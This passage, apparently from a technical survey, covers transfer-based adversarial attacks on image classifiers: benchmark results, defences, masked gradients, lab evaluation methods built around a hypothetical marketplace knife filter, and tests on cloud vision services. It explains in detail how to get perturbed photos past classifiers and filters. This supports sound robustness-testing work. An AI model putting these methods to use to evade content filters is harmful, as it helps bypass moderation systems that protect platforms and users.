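The benchmark also supports the argument about smooth perturbations. TIM, which blurs the gradient, averages a 31.1% success rate on the seven undefended networks, slightly below MI-FGSM's 34.3%, but its 32.3% success rate against DiffPure is more than twice MI-FGSM's. BSR, which rearranges blocks of the image, averages 84.5% on the undefended networks but 32.4% against DiffPure, about the same as TIM. An attack's rank on undefended networks is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on purified images.

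NRP's row is harder to interpret because I-FGSM scores 42.3% there, higher than on any of the seven undefended targets. The purifier may damage some images enough to cause errors on its own, or the classifier behind it may resemble ResNet-50. The benchmark does not report success rates for unaltered images, which would settle this.

### Errors that the attack didn't cause

The same gap in the benchmark affects the results for adversarial training most. All 27 gradient-based attacks score between 39.7% and 49.7% on the adversarially trained model, and 21 of them score below 44%. These attacks differ widely on undefended networks, so it is unlikely that they all cause errors on about 40% of the images here.

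A better explanation is that the model makes most of these errors without any attack, and the benchmark's success rate counts them. Wang and colleagues cite Wong and colleagues as the source of the model. On the full ImageNet validation set, the version trained with ε = 2/255 misclassifies 39.1% of unaltered images, and the one trained with ε = 4/255 misclassifies 44.6%. The benchmark may have used either version. I-FGSM's 39.7% fits the first, but it would also fit the second if the benchmark's 1,000 images are somewhat easier than average.

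If the error rate without an attack is 39.1%, and attacks rarely correct a mistake, MI-FGSM fools only about 2% of the images the model would otherwise get right. SSA fools about 11% of them and OPS about 36%. The raw rate for MI-FGSM is 40.6% with adversarial training and 13.3% with DiffPure, but most of that difference probably comes from the adversarially trained model's lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Those errors still matter to an operator, but they don't indicate weakness to transfer attacks.

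### Strong attacks against strong defences

Many defences aim to resist much smaller perturbations than 16/255. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks at 4/255, the ImageNet budget on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. Nine were transfer attacks with an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate, and four used queries. The study ran them on 5,000 ImageNet images and counted a success whenever the attack changed the model's prediction, so an image that the model already misclassified counted only if the attack changed its wrong label to another one.

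LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks in the study, trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and attacks the sets of weights this produces. Its success rate fell from 87.39% on an undefended network to 2.17% on one defended with standard adversarial training (Salman et al., 2020). When both targets were ResNet-50s, it fell from 90.11% to 2.92%. MI-FGSM's success rate on the defended ResNet-50 was 1.68%.

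That network was still vulnerable to other attacks. AutoAttack, a standard suite of mostly white-box attacks, succeeded 43.84% of the time, and Square, a query attack that needs no surrogate, 16.05%. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps a defended network a lot. Secrecy did much less to protect the benchmark's undefended convolutional networks from SSA, though SSA's budget was four times as large there.

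Raising the budget to 16/255 did not make the transfer attacks effective. Against standard adversarial training, only three attacks exceeded a 20% success rate, and all three query the target. More computation didn't help much either. In one test, MI-FGSM fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 88.8% of the time and the defended one 10.5% of the time. Using five times as many iterations raised its success rate against the defended model only to 12.7%.

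Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The best-protected models combined adversarial training with large-scale pretraining and heavy data augmentation, and MI-FGSM fooled them less than 1% of the time. Making these models larger lowered AutoAttack's success but had little effect on the transfer attacks.

One model, which combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one to recover some accuracy on clean images, had the second-highest accuracy of the nine under AutoAttack. Yet MI-FGSM and several other transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary component shares weaknesses with ordinary surrogates. A model that ranks well against white-box attacks therefore may not rank as well against transfer attacks.

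### Matching the surrogate to the defence

An attacker can use an adversarially trained surrogate instead of an ordinary one, since such networks are freely available. Djilani and colleagues repeated their tests with one, a WideResNet-101-2, and added an adversarially trained Swin-B for the attacks that need several surrogates. Success rates against defended targets rose by 6.42 percentage points on average.

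The relative gains were largest on the strongest models. Ghost Networks, which randomly varies the surrogate's skip connections to imitate many networks, rose from 0.53% to 8.16% on a defended Swin-L. BASES, which uses queries to adjust the weights of an ensemble of surrogates, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the robust surrogates lowered success by 35.19 points on average. That drop may depend on the targets, the budget and how robust the surrogate is. Jiang and Chen, by contrast, found that MI-FGSM transferred better on average from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than from an ordinary one. Djilani and colleagues acknowledge that they studied extremely robust models and left mildly robust ones to others.

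Matching the surrogate's robustness to the target's helps because it brings the two networks' gradients into closer alignment, which is the only factor in Demontis and colleagues' formula that the attacker can influence. Djilani and colleagues measured this alignment on 1,000 images and found that robust targets' gradients were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. They add that an attacker using an ordinary surrogate finds weaknesses that adversarial training has already removed from the target, while one using a robust surrogate finds those that remain.

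Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested the same idea on a larger scale, with nine attacks and 181 models. They used budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Unlike the benchmark, their study reports each group's error rate without an attack. The table gives average error rates for the defended targets. In the last column, the attacker can choose both the attack and the type of surrogate.

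| Dataset | No attack | Best attack, ordinary surrogate | Best choice of attack and surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.28% | 16.89% | 29.47% |
| ImageNet | 28.34% | 32.01% | 36.23% |

On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an ordinary surrogate added 4.61 points to the error rate, while the best from a defended surrogate added 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet the factor was 2.15, based on a game-theoretic calculation in which the operator sometimes deploys an undefended model so that the attacker can't predict which model is in use. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that tests with only ordinary surrogates have severely underestimated the threat to defended models.

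The factors apply to the errors the attack adds, which are few on ImageNet. The better choice of surrogate raises the error rate there by only 4.2 points, compared with 12.6 on CIFAR-10. This agrees fairly well with *RobustBlack*, in which robust surrogates multiplied some very low success rates but left them low. OPS, which *RobustBlack* didn't test, is the best attack from an ordinary surrogate in both rows. At 4/255 on ImageNet it added only 3.67 points, so its high scores in the benchmark depend partly on the larger budget.

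An attacker who wants a surrogate that matches the target's defence doesn't seem to need the most robust one available. Fenaux and colleagues tested ten CIFAR-10 surrogates spread across the range of robustness and found no clear relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred to other defended models. The correlations lay between −0.5 and 0.5, but ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

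LGV is an exception to the matching rule. On ImageNet, it raised the error rate of undefended targets by 38.9 points with an ordinary surrogate and still raised it by 31.9 points with the most robust one. Both research teams suspect that LGV's extra training at a high learning rate undoes much of the surrogate's adversarial training.

An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence must guess which surrogate to use. Fenaux and colleagues calculated how much an operator loses by revealing whether there is a defence. When the attacker could choose freely among the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10, so keeping the defence secret added little protection in these tests.

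### Masked gradients

A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, because they can ignore the target's weights and submit an image made on another network. With the same images and budget, a competent white-box attack should therefore succeed at least as often as a transfer attack. If a transfer attack fools a defended model 60% of the time and a white-box attack only 20%, the white-box attack has missed perturbations that work, and the model's accuracy under attack is at most 40%, not the 80% measured with the white-box attack.

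The usual cause is a masked gradient, one that gives the attacker no useful direction although the model is still vulnerable. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. A tiny change in a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and I-FGSM never moves the image. A transfer attacker uses the surrogate's gradient instead. If that gradient leads the attacker to raise a pixel from 100 to 116, the rounded value jumps from 96 to 128, so the defence doubles the perturbation at that pixel.

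*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways in which defences obscure gradients:

- The defence includes a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative, or computes the gradient incorrectly.
- It randomises the network or the input, so the gradient changes from one run to the next.
- It runs many network evaluations in a row, each on the output of the one before, so the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control.

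In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed security against white-box attacks without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obscured gradients. They developed attacks for each of the three types of obscured gradient. If a defence uses rounding, an attacker can keep the rounding when computing the output but treat its derivative as 1 when computing the gradient. If a defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

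Adversarial training can also mask gradients if engineers do it badly. Djilani and colleagues describe an experiment by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues in which training on small perturbations masked the gradients, and a black-box attack got past the defence by doubling its budget. Training on larger perturbations made the model more robust.

In a related failure, Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples without a random start. It classified 85.2% of clean images correctly but none of those perturbed by PGD, because it had learned to resist only the kind of perturbation used in training. A developer who tested such a network with the same one-step attack could easily think it secure.

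*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats the success of black-box attacks where white-box attacks fail as a strong sign of obscured gradients. If a model resists white-box attacks very well but black-box attacks only fairly well, this suggests a mixture of real robustness and obscured gradients.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack* easily passes this check, since AutoAttack had a success rate of 43.84%, compared with 2.92% for the best transfer attack. The model in Wang and colleagues' benchmark probably passes too. When Wong and colleagues tested the version trained with a budget of 2/255, PGD with the same budget produced an error rate of 56.6%. In the benchmark, SSA produced an error rate of 46.0% with eight times that budget, although on different images.

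Passing the check doesn't prove that the white-box test was sound, because the transfer attack may have failed for another reason, such as the use of an ordinary surrogate against a robust target. Testers often look for several other symptoms of obscured gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that the usual list of five does not catch every case, and they are particularly concerned about defences that inject random noise into the network.

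Diffusion purification has two of the three features in the textbook's list, since it adds random noise and then runs a network many times in sequence. A low white-box success rate against it is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker has dealt with both. A tester can reduce the risk of overestimating robustness by running white-box, query and transfer attacks on the same images and counting the model as fooled on an image if any attack succeeds.

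## How to simulate a real attacker in a laboratory test

To estimate the threat from an outside attacker, an evaluator has to withhold whatever that attacker wouldn't have, starting with the target model's weights. Many evaluators also withhold query access and use transfer attacks to simulate the attacker.

### Why evaluators leave out queries

In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) sorted 164 attacks by what each assumes about the attacker. They note that a service may limit queries or charge for them, and that attackers may send few queries to avoid suspicion. Some attackers get no answers. For example, a person who sends malware to a victim can't see how the victim's classifier labels it.

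Query attacks can also be easy to notice because the attacker sends a long series of nearly identical images, which an operator can detect by monitoring the query history. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* and conclude that transfer attacks are more suitable for studying real-world threats. A transfer attacker can also try the same finished image on many systems with almost no extra effort.

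These reasons don't apply everywhere. If a company ships its model to customers inside an encrypted part of a processor, anyone who owns the device can query the model without limit, so a query-free test underestimates that attacker.

### Stating what the attacker knows

Suya and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge along four dimensions, which an evaluator can specify before the test. For example, an online marketplace might use a classifier to sort sellers' photographs, then block those of prohibited items, such as knives. The evaluator wants to know whether a seller could get such a photograph past the filter.

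| Dimension | Possible values | Choice for the marketplace test |
|---|---|---|
| Access to queries | None, or some | None before the final submission |
| What the service returns | Label only, scores for the top few labels, or all scores | Label only |
| Overlap with the target's training data | None, partial or complete | Partial: product photographs from other websites |
| Amount of the attacker's own data | Too little or enough to train a useful surrogate | Enough |

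The second dimension matters once the attacker can query the target. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks with a limit of 10,000 queries. The best attack that used only labels succeeded about 20% of the time, while an attack that used all the scores succeeded almost every time. Many commercial services return scores for only the top few labels, but the researchers found only one published attack designed for that case.

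### Running the test

1. **Choose the surrogates.** Engineers often build a classifier by retraining a public network on their own images. If the surrogate starts from the same public network, the test simulates an attacker who has guessed that starting point. The evaluator should use several networks with different architectures and origins, including an adversarially trained one, because ordinary surrogates alone understate the risk to a defended target.
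2. **Fix the images, the budget and the definition of success.** The evaluator selects 1,000 photographs of prohibited items and sets ε to 16, perhaps with further runs at 4 and 8. A success is a prohibited item that receives an allowed label. Mistaking one kind of knife for another would count in an ordinary untargeted test, but it wouldn't help the seller.
3. **Craft the adversarial examples.** If an attack has settings to choose, such as NAA's layer, the evaluator chooses them by attacking a spare network that stands in for the target.
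4. **Send the images through the target's whole pipeline.** The evaluator saves each example as an ordinary image file, which rounds its pixel values to whole numbers, and then applies the marketplace's own resizing and compression.
5. **Submit each image once** and record the label.
6. **Run the controls.** These are the unaltered photographs, copies with random noise of the same ε, and a white-box attack on the target, all sent through the same pipeline.

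Step 4 is easy to skip. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, observe that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger pipelines. Djilani and colleagues cite earlier work in which black-box attacks became seven times less effective when they ignored the target's preprocessing, while attacks that accounted for the preprocessing easily overcame it. The evaluator should therefore run the test twice, once with an attacker who ignores the pipeline and once with one who builds a plausible version of it into the surrogate.

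The next table uses invented figures to show how the results might look. Suppose the filter misses 80 of the 1,000 unaltered photographs, a clean error rate of 8%. An attack can then turn a correct answer into a wrong one only for the remaining 920.

| Version of the photograph | Missed by the filter | Share of 920 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 9 | 1.0% | ±0.6 points |
| MI-FGSM | 110 | 12.0% | ±2.1 points |
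| NAA | 150 | 16.3% | ±2.4 points |
| SSA | 240 | 26.1% | ±2.8 points |
| Any of the three transfer attacks | 290 | 31.5% | ±3.0 points |
| White-box attack | 870 | 94.6% | ±1.5 points |

The "any" row describes a seller who submits three versions of each photograph, so the evaluator should report it separately from the single-submission rates.

The unaltered photographs are necessary because a model may misclassify many of them without any attack. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, expanded their earlier study to test 23 transfer attacks against 11 defences, with ε = 16/255 and mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. One adversarially trained model misclassified 22.2% of unaltered images, 22.6% of MI-FGSM examples and 24.8% of NAA examples. MI-FGSM therefore added only 0.4 percentage points to the error rate. This supports the earlier suspicion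 that most "successes" against the adversarially trained model in Wang and colleagues' benchmark were errors the model would have made anyway.

The margins in the table account only for the random choice of photographs. Randomness within the attacks adds little. When Zhao and colleagues ran each of 23 attacks five times on 1,000 images, 16 gave identical results in all five runs, and the success rates of the other seven had standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points. The choice of surrogate can change the success rate far more than this randomness does, so the evaluator should report the rate for each surrogate as well as the average.

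### What MI-FGSM, NAA and SSA each test

Three attacks are most useful together if each can succeed for a different reason. The comparison in the last column of this table helps to check why an attack succeeded.

| Attack | What success suggests about the target | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, 10 iterations | Its loss rises in much the same direction as the surrogate's | I-FGSM |
| NAA on a middle layer, with momentum | It relies on internal features that the surrogate also uses | MI-FGSM |
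| SSA with 20 copies and momentum | It is vulnerable to perturbations that work across many different mixes of frequencies | DIM with 20 copies |

In the marketplace example, 50 photographs got past the filter when altered with MI-FGSM or NAA but not with SSA, so a test using only SSA, the strongest attack, would have missed them. If NAA succeeded on many photographs where MI-FGSM failed, the engineers could check whether the filter depends on a few features common to many networks, such as the shine of a blade. If SSA did far better than MI-FGSM, the low MI-FGSM rate would probably reflect overfitting to the surrogate, so it wouldn't be good evidence that the filter is robust. These diagnoses are tentative because NAA and SSA both use MI-FGSM's update rule and the three attacks partly exploit the same weaknesses.

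Part of SSA's large lead over DIM in Wang and colleagues' benchmark may come from averaging over more copies, since SSA used 20 copies and DIM used one. Zhao and colleagues didn't test SSA, but they found that the number of copies changed how DIM ranked against other attacks. For examples made on Inception-v3 and tested on ResNet-50, variance tuning with 20 copies per iteration beat DIM with one copy, 68.6% to 65.4%, but DIM reached 76.5% when it also averaged over 20 copies. With equal numbers of copies, DIM beat all four later input-transformation attacks in the study.

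The study also helps to explain NAA's poor result in that benchmark. Zhao and colleagues attacked the second of ResNet-50's four groups of layers and ran NAA for 50 iterations. NAA's examples fooled Inception-v3 85.0% of the time, compared with 55.8% for MI-FGSM, whereas in the benchmark both attacks succeeded about 38% of the time. ResNet-50 can therefore be a good surrogate for NAA. Attacks on the last group of layers transferred much worse in the same study, which supports the earlier suspicion about the benchmark's choice of layer. FIA did slightly better than NAA on all four undefended targets, contrary to the ranking in NAA's original paper.

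Few evaluations test defences against all three methods. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran all three against the same five defences. Zhao and colleagues tested MI-FGSM and NAA but not SSA, while Djilani and colleagues tested only MI-FGSM. Any set of test attacks should also include one of the stronger recent attacks, such as OPS.

### Errors that make the attacker too strong or too weak

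Tuning an attack on the target makes the simulated attacker too strong. If an evaluator tries NAA on ten layers, submits 1,000 images to the target for each layer and reports the best result, the attack has used 10,000 queries, even if the evaluator describes it as query-free. Choosing the surrogate or the number of iterations based on the target's outputs causes the same problem.

An attacker who can't test on the target can learn little from the surrogate about when to stop. Suya and colleagues found that attacks fooled the surrogates completely almost at once, while success on the target kept rising for much longer. In an attack on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success on the target peaked after about ten iterations, but the loss on the surrogate kept climbing. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting transfer success against the number of iterations. An evaluator can make this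 plot for the stand-in network, choose a number of iterations from it, and use that number on the real target.

An attack also looks stronger in a test when the surrogates and targets share training data. Zhao and colleagues followed common practice by using surrogates and targets trained on the same ImageNet images, and they did not study transfer between datasets. Suya and colleagues consider training data with no overlap the most realistic setting for commercial services, whose training data is often secret. They mention earlier work in which removing the overlap greatly reduced attack success. They also found no published attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data from a different source, although they think this may be the most relevant case in practice. In the marketplace test, the evaluator would need to collect product photographs elsewhere and train the surrogates on those.

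Weak attacks, by contrast, make the target look safer than it is. They can persist in the literature because comparisons are often unfair. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* also identifies this problem, along with too narrow a choice of surrogates and targets. Easy targets hide the differences between attacks. Suya and colleagues found that nearly every attack succeeded almost 100% of the time on ordinary networks with a generous budget, but that the best and worst differed by about 30 percentage points on an adversarially trained one. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports a success rate of 93.48% for one transfer attack on undefended ImageNet models, close to white-box results, but none of the transfer-attack papers it compared had tested defended models.

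Comparing attacks after the same number of iterations can also be misleading. Suya and colleagues compared MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with DIM, with SMI-FGSM, which averages gradients over transformed copies. In a targeted test on DenseNet-201, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse after the same number of iterations. But each of its iterations took about half as long, and it did better when both attacks ran for 30 minutes per batch. Running longer raised its success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks by running time, because an attacker with more time has no reason to stop at a conventional number of iterations.

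A developer can also fit a defence too closely to the attacks used to build it. NRP, a purifier trained on perturbations that distort a network's features, let through 3.9% of examples from CDA, an attack that trains a network to generate smooth perturbations. It let through 93.3% of examples from PI, a relative of MI-FGSM whose perturbations are rougher. DiffPure, which relies on random noise, let through 62.0% of the CDA examples and 20.4% of the PI examples. A tester who used only one of these attacks would have chosen the weaker defence against the other.

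### Measuring how visible the changes are

Perturbations with the same budget ε can differ in how visible they are. Zhao and colleagues used five measures of image quality to compare attacks at ε = 16. The table shows some of their results, with the attacks' success rates on Inception-v3.

| Attack | Success rate | Typical change per pixel value | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6% | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
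| MI-FGSM | 55.8% | 14.6 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| DIM | 69.8% | 10.2 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| NAA | 85.0% | 11.9 | 0.653 | 0.207 | 109.4 |
| CDA | 97.8% | 15.7 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |

The typical change is a root-mean-square value, calculated here from the published signal-to-noise ratios. SSIM compares the local structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. LPIPS estimates how different two images look by comparing their features inside a neural network, and FID uses such features to compare collections of images. Lower values are better for both LPIPS and FID.

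MI-FGSM changed pixel values by 46% more than PGD at the same ε. This fits Dong and colleagues' alternative explanation that momentum helps partly because it uses more of the perturbation budget. NAA's changes look less visible than MI-FGSM's on every measure in the table except FID, perhaps because FID depends on the kind of internal features that NAA disrupts.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealth may conflict with transferability, since nearly all the transfer attacks were more visible than PGD. The conflict isn't strict, because DIM transferred better than MI-FGSM and also had better values on every stealth measure here except FID. An evaluator who reports success at a fixed ε should therefore add at least two of these measures, or compare attacks at equal visibility.

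Measures of image quality only approximate human judgment. The researchers also showed ten graduate students 3,000 pairs of adversarial images and asked which image in each pair had higher visual quality. Attacks that use generator networks, such as CDA, were rated lowest. But the students knew about adversarial examples and compared altered images with each other, so the study doesn't show whether a marketplace moderator would notice the alterations. A more realistic test would mix altered and unaltered photographs and ask moderators to flag suspicious ones. If no person reviews the uploads, the attacker has little need to keep the alterations hard to see.

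Software may detect attacks that people miss. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 24 attacks, including PGD, had produced an image. It was right 60.4% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. The labels returned by the target can also reveal an attack. For example, the target classified almost all CDA examples as "harp", and an operator who saw hundreds of unrelated uploads receive that label would have good reason to investigate.

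### Whether real attackers compute gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection to such tests. They argue that abundant real-world evidence shows attackers using simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security practitioners have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial examples. Their case studies include 100 phishing pages designed to evade detection and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing competition. Suya and colleagues draw on this work in saying that attackers prefer effective, low-effort methods that they can automate, and that total effort is the measure that matters.

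The test should not rely on transfer attacks alone, because a seller is more likely to crop the photograph, blur it or cover part of the knife than to install a surrogate network. A filter that resists SSA may still fail when the knife is half hidden. The marketplace's evaluator should include these simple changes in the test and report their success rates alongside those of the transfer attacks.

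The objection is weaker as a prediction, because it rests on what attackers have done while simple tactics still worked. An operator who blocks those tactics gives attackers a reason to try more difficult ones. Transfer attacks also take less effort than they used to, because researchers publish ready-made code for dozens of them. One skilled person could package that code as a tool for sellers who know nothing about machine learning. Evidence about phishing pages also may not apply to product photographs, since the attackers differ in skill and in how much they stand to gain.

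### Attackers who add queries or better surrogates

Other attackers could do more than the test allows. The simplest extension is to start with a transfer attack and use queries only for the images on which it fails. Suya and colleagues tried this with Square, a query attack that changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. They gave the attacker four surrogates and access to all the target's scores.

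| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF, an earlier attack, uses surrogates to choose promising directions for its queries. In its original evaluation, it needed fewer queries than a version of Square that used no surrogates. With the same resources, a simple combination of Square and surrogates needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF.

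For an undefended target, a submit-once test can therefore miss most of what an attacker could achieve with a modest number of queries. An evaluator can add a second stage that continues attacking the failed images, with limits of 10, 100 and 1,000 queries. The attack should receive only what the real service would return. The operator can use the success rate at each limit to decide how strictly to ration queries.

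Extra queries help an attacker less when the target is defended. In one of Djilani and colleagues' tests on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, doubling the number of queries raised the success rate of TREMBA, an attack that combines surrogates with queries, from 32.7% to 37.8%. It raised the success rate of BASES, another such attack, only from 13.8% to 14.1%.

An attacker can also build a better surrogate by training it on the target's outputs for a set of queries. Suya and colleagues cite a method that needs at least 4 million queries for models trained on CIFAR-10, which has only small images and ten classes. That many queries would be hard to hide from most services, but the attacker only has to make them once and can then reuse the surrogate for any number of transfer attacks.

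### What a low transfer rate can show

A successful transfer attack proves that the target is vulnerable to at least one attacker with the stated knowledge. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the target is robust. If none of 920 adversarial photographs passed the filter, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 0.3%, but only for similar photographs and the same attacks, surrogates and settings.

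A low success rate is more informative when compared with other results from the same test. If a new version of the filter cuts SSA's success rate from 26% to 5% without raising the clean error rate, it resists that attack better. A large gap between the white-box and transfer rates means the operator depends heavily on keeping the weights secret. In the invented results, the white-box attack passes the filter 95% of the time and the best single transfer attack 26%, so a leak of the weights would make the filter nearly useless against a skilled attacker.

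A low success rate per photograph can also add up to a high risk. If each adversarial photograph has a 2% chance of passing and the chances are independent, a seller who submits 100 different photographs has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Whether 2% is low enough depends on how many blocked uploads the marketplace allows before it suspends the account, and on how easily the seller can open another.

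## Results against deployed systems and physical objects

Researchers who test a commercial service from outside don't know its labels, preprocessing or usual error rate, which an operator testing their own filter would know. They also can't inspect the service to find out why an attack failed. Their results are less exact than laboratory results, but they come from systems that people use.

### An early test on Clarifai

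Liu and colleagues ran such a test in 2016 on Clarifai, a commercial online image classification service. They submitted 100 ordinary photographs and judged all the returned labels to be correct. They then submitted 400 adversarial images, half generated using VGG-16 and half using an ensemble of four networks. Half of each group were targeted.

Most of the untargeted images fooled Clarifai, though the paper doesn't give an exact rate. The table shows the results for the targeted images alongside the laboratory result for ResNet-152, which was not one of the surrogates.

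| Surrogate | Clarifai: label unrelated to the photograph | Clarifai: label close to the target | ResNet-152: target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% | 2% |
| Four networks together | 76% | 18% | 38% |

The laboratory test correctly predicted that targeted attacks from one surrogate would nearly always fail and that using several surrogates would help. But the four-network attack succeeded twice as often in the laboratory as on Clarifai. Some of that gap may come from the labels, because Clarifai doesn't use ImageNet's categories and the researchers had to judge which labels were close enough. The perturbations were also large, with an average change of about 24 for VGG-16 and 31 for the four networks, compared with the usual limit of 16.

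### Four cloud vision services

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) was a much larger study that attacked Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. The researchers combined nine attacks with surrogates that differed in architecture, depth and training. They tested the resulting 180 settings on the same 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The attacks included FGSM and PGD but not MI-FGSM, NAA or SSA. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 25 out of 255, and the researchers admit that people can notice some mild noise at that level.

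Success was harder to define than in the laboratory because a cloud service returns several labels with confidence scores, and the right one may not come first. For one photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. The researchers therefore used each service's answers to the unaltered photographs to list the acceptable labels for each class. An attack succeeded if no acceptable label scored above a threshold of 50% for Google and AWS, or 10% for the other two services. To measure targeted success, they also counted how often the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate.

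| Service | No acceptable label | Surrogate's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These averages cover all the settings with ResNet surrogates, so they describe an attacker who picks an attack and a surrogate at random. Mao and colleagues warn against using them to rank the services, since the services use different thresholds and label lists. The rates also include any errors a service would have made on the unaltered photographs. In a second test, three of the services classified faces by gender, and their average error rates under attack were between 3% and 12%.

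An attacker who chooses the surrogate and attack well can do much better than the average. A separate regression on VGG surrogates estimates how much each service, attack and network depth adds to the success rate. Its estimates for FGSM on a pretrained VGG-16 add up to a success rate of about 45% on Google and 29% on AWS.

The cloud study's averages are lower than laboratory rates for comparable attacks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM fooled seven undefended networks 28.5% of the time on average and I-FGSM 19.6%, with a smaller perturbation budget. Several differences could explain the gap. The cloud study trained its surrogates on only about 5,000 photographs, and some of its attacks use the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, which tends to transfer badly. A service could also return any of several acceptable labels without being counted as wrong.

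### Which laboratory findings held

On the cloud services, FGSM's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of PGD, its iterative counterpart. This matches the original MI-FGSM laboratory experiments, in which FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM. Mao and colleagues recommend that operators try FGSM first, but they didn't compare it with any of the later methods designed to fix the poor transfer of iterative attacks.

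The advice to choose a simpler surrogate held up less well. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates produce more transferable examples. When Mao and colleagues tested object classification on the cloud services, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did about equally well as surrogates, and the 16-layer VGG beat both shallower and deeper VGGs by about 8 points. The shallowest ResNet did better than the deepest only in the gender task, by about 2 points. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Demontis and colleagues varied regularisation, while Mao and colleagues varied depth.

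An earlier laboratory study also found that examples made on VGG networks transferred to all targets, while those made on other networks rarely fooled models from a different family. No architecture had this advantage on the cloud services.

Pretraining the surrogate had mixed effects. On the object task, a surrogate pretrained on all of ImageNet was about 5% more accurate, but its adversarial examples were 1.8 points less likely to cause an error. They were, however, 2 points more likely to make the service return the same wrong label as the surrogate. In the gender task, pretraining improved the attacks on both men's and women's faces. An attacker therefore can't assume that a more accurate surrogate will produce better attacks.

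The researchers also tested whether an example transfers better when the surrogate is very confident in its wrong answer. Some attacks control this confidence through the gap between the two highest logits. A larger logit gap often didn't improve transfer to the services, but a larger gap between the two highest probabilities was associated with better transfer. Logits are a poor measure of confidence because their scale is partly arbitrary. Doubling every logit doubles the gap without changing the network's label.

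Surprisingly, a method that used no gradients caused errors on all four platforms at rates well above the averages for the nine attacks. The researchers changed every pixel value by +0.1 or −0.1 at random and drew new patterns until one fooled the surrogate, with a limit of 1,000 tries. These images caused errors on Google 39.1% of the time, on Baidu 36.7%, on Alibaba 25.4% and on AWS 16.5%.

Mao and colleagues conclude that a perturbation's L2 norm matters more than its L∞ norm. Across their attacks, the L2 norm's correlation with the error rate exceeded 0.8, while the L∞ norm's was at most 0.41. This supports the suspicion that MI-FGSM works partly because it uses more of its perturbation budget than I-FGSM does. But noise this heavy may also just make a photograph hard to recognise. Submitting random patterns that had not fooled the surrogate would show how much of the effect came from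 the surrogate.

A more recent test on Baidu Cloud used 60 images and Inception-v3 as the surrogate. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports that its attack beat several competitors, including MI-FGSM with global momentum initialisation, by at least 5 percentage points, whether success meant that the top label was wrong or that the right label was missing from the top five. But 5 points is only three of the 60 images, so this is only weak evidence about which attack works best on the service.

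### From labels to descriptions

Many commercial systems now use multimodal language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in sentences rather than with a label from a fixed list. Typically, an image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a language model writes the answer from it. MI-FGSM, NAA and SSA all work against one correct label, which a free-form description doesn't have, so the attacker needs a different objective.

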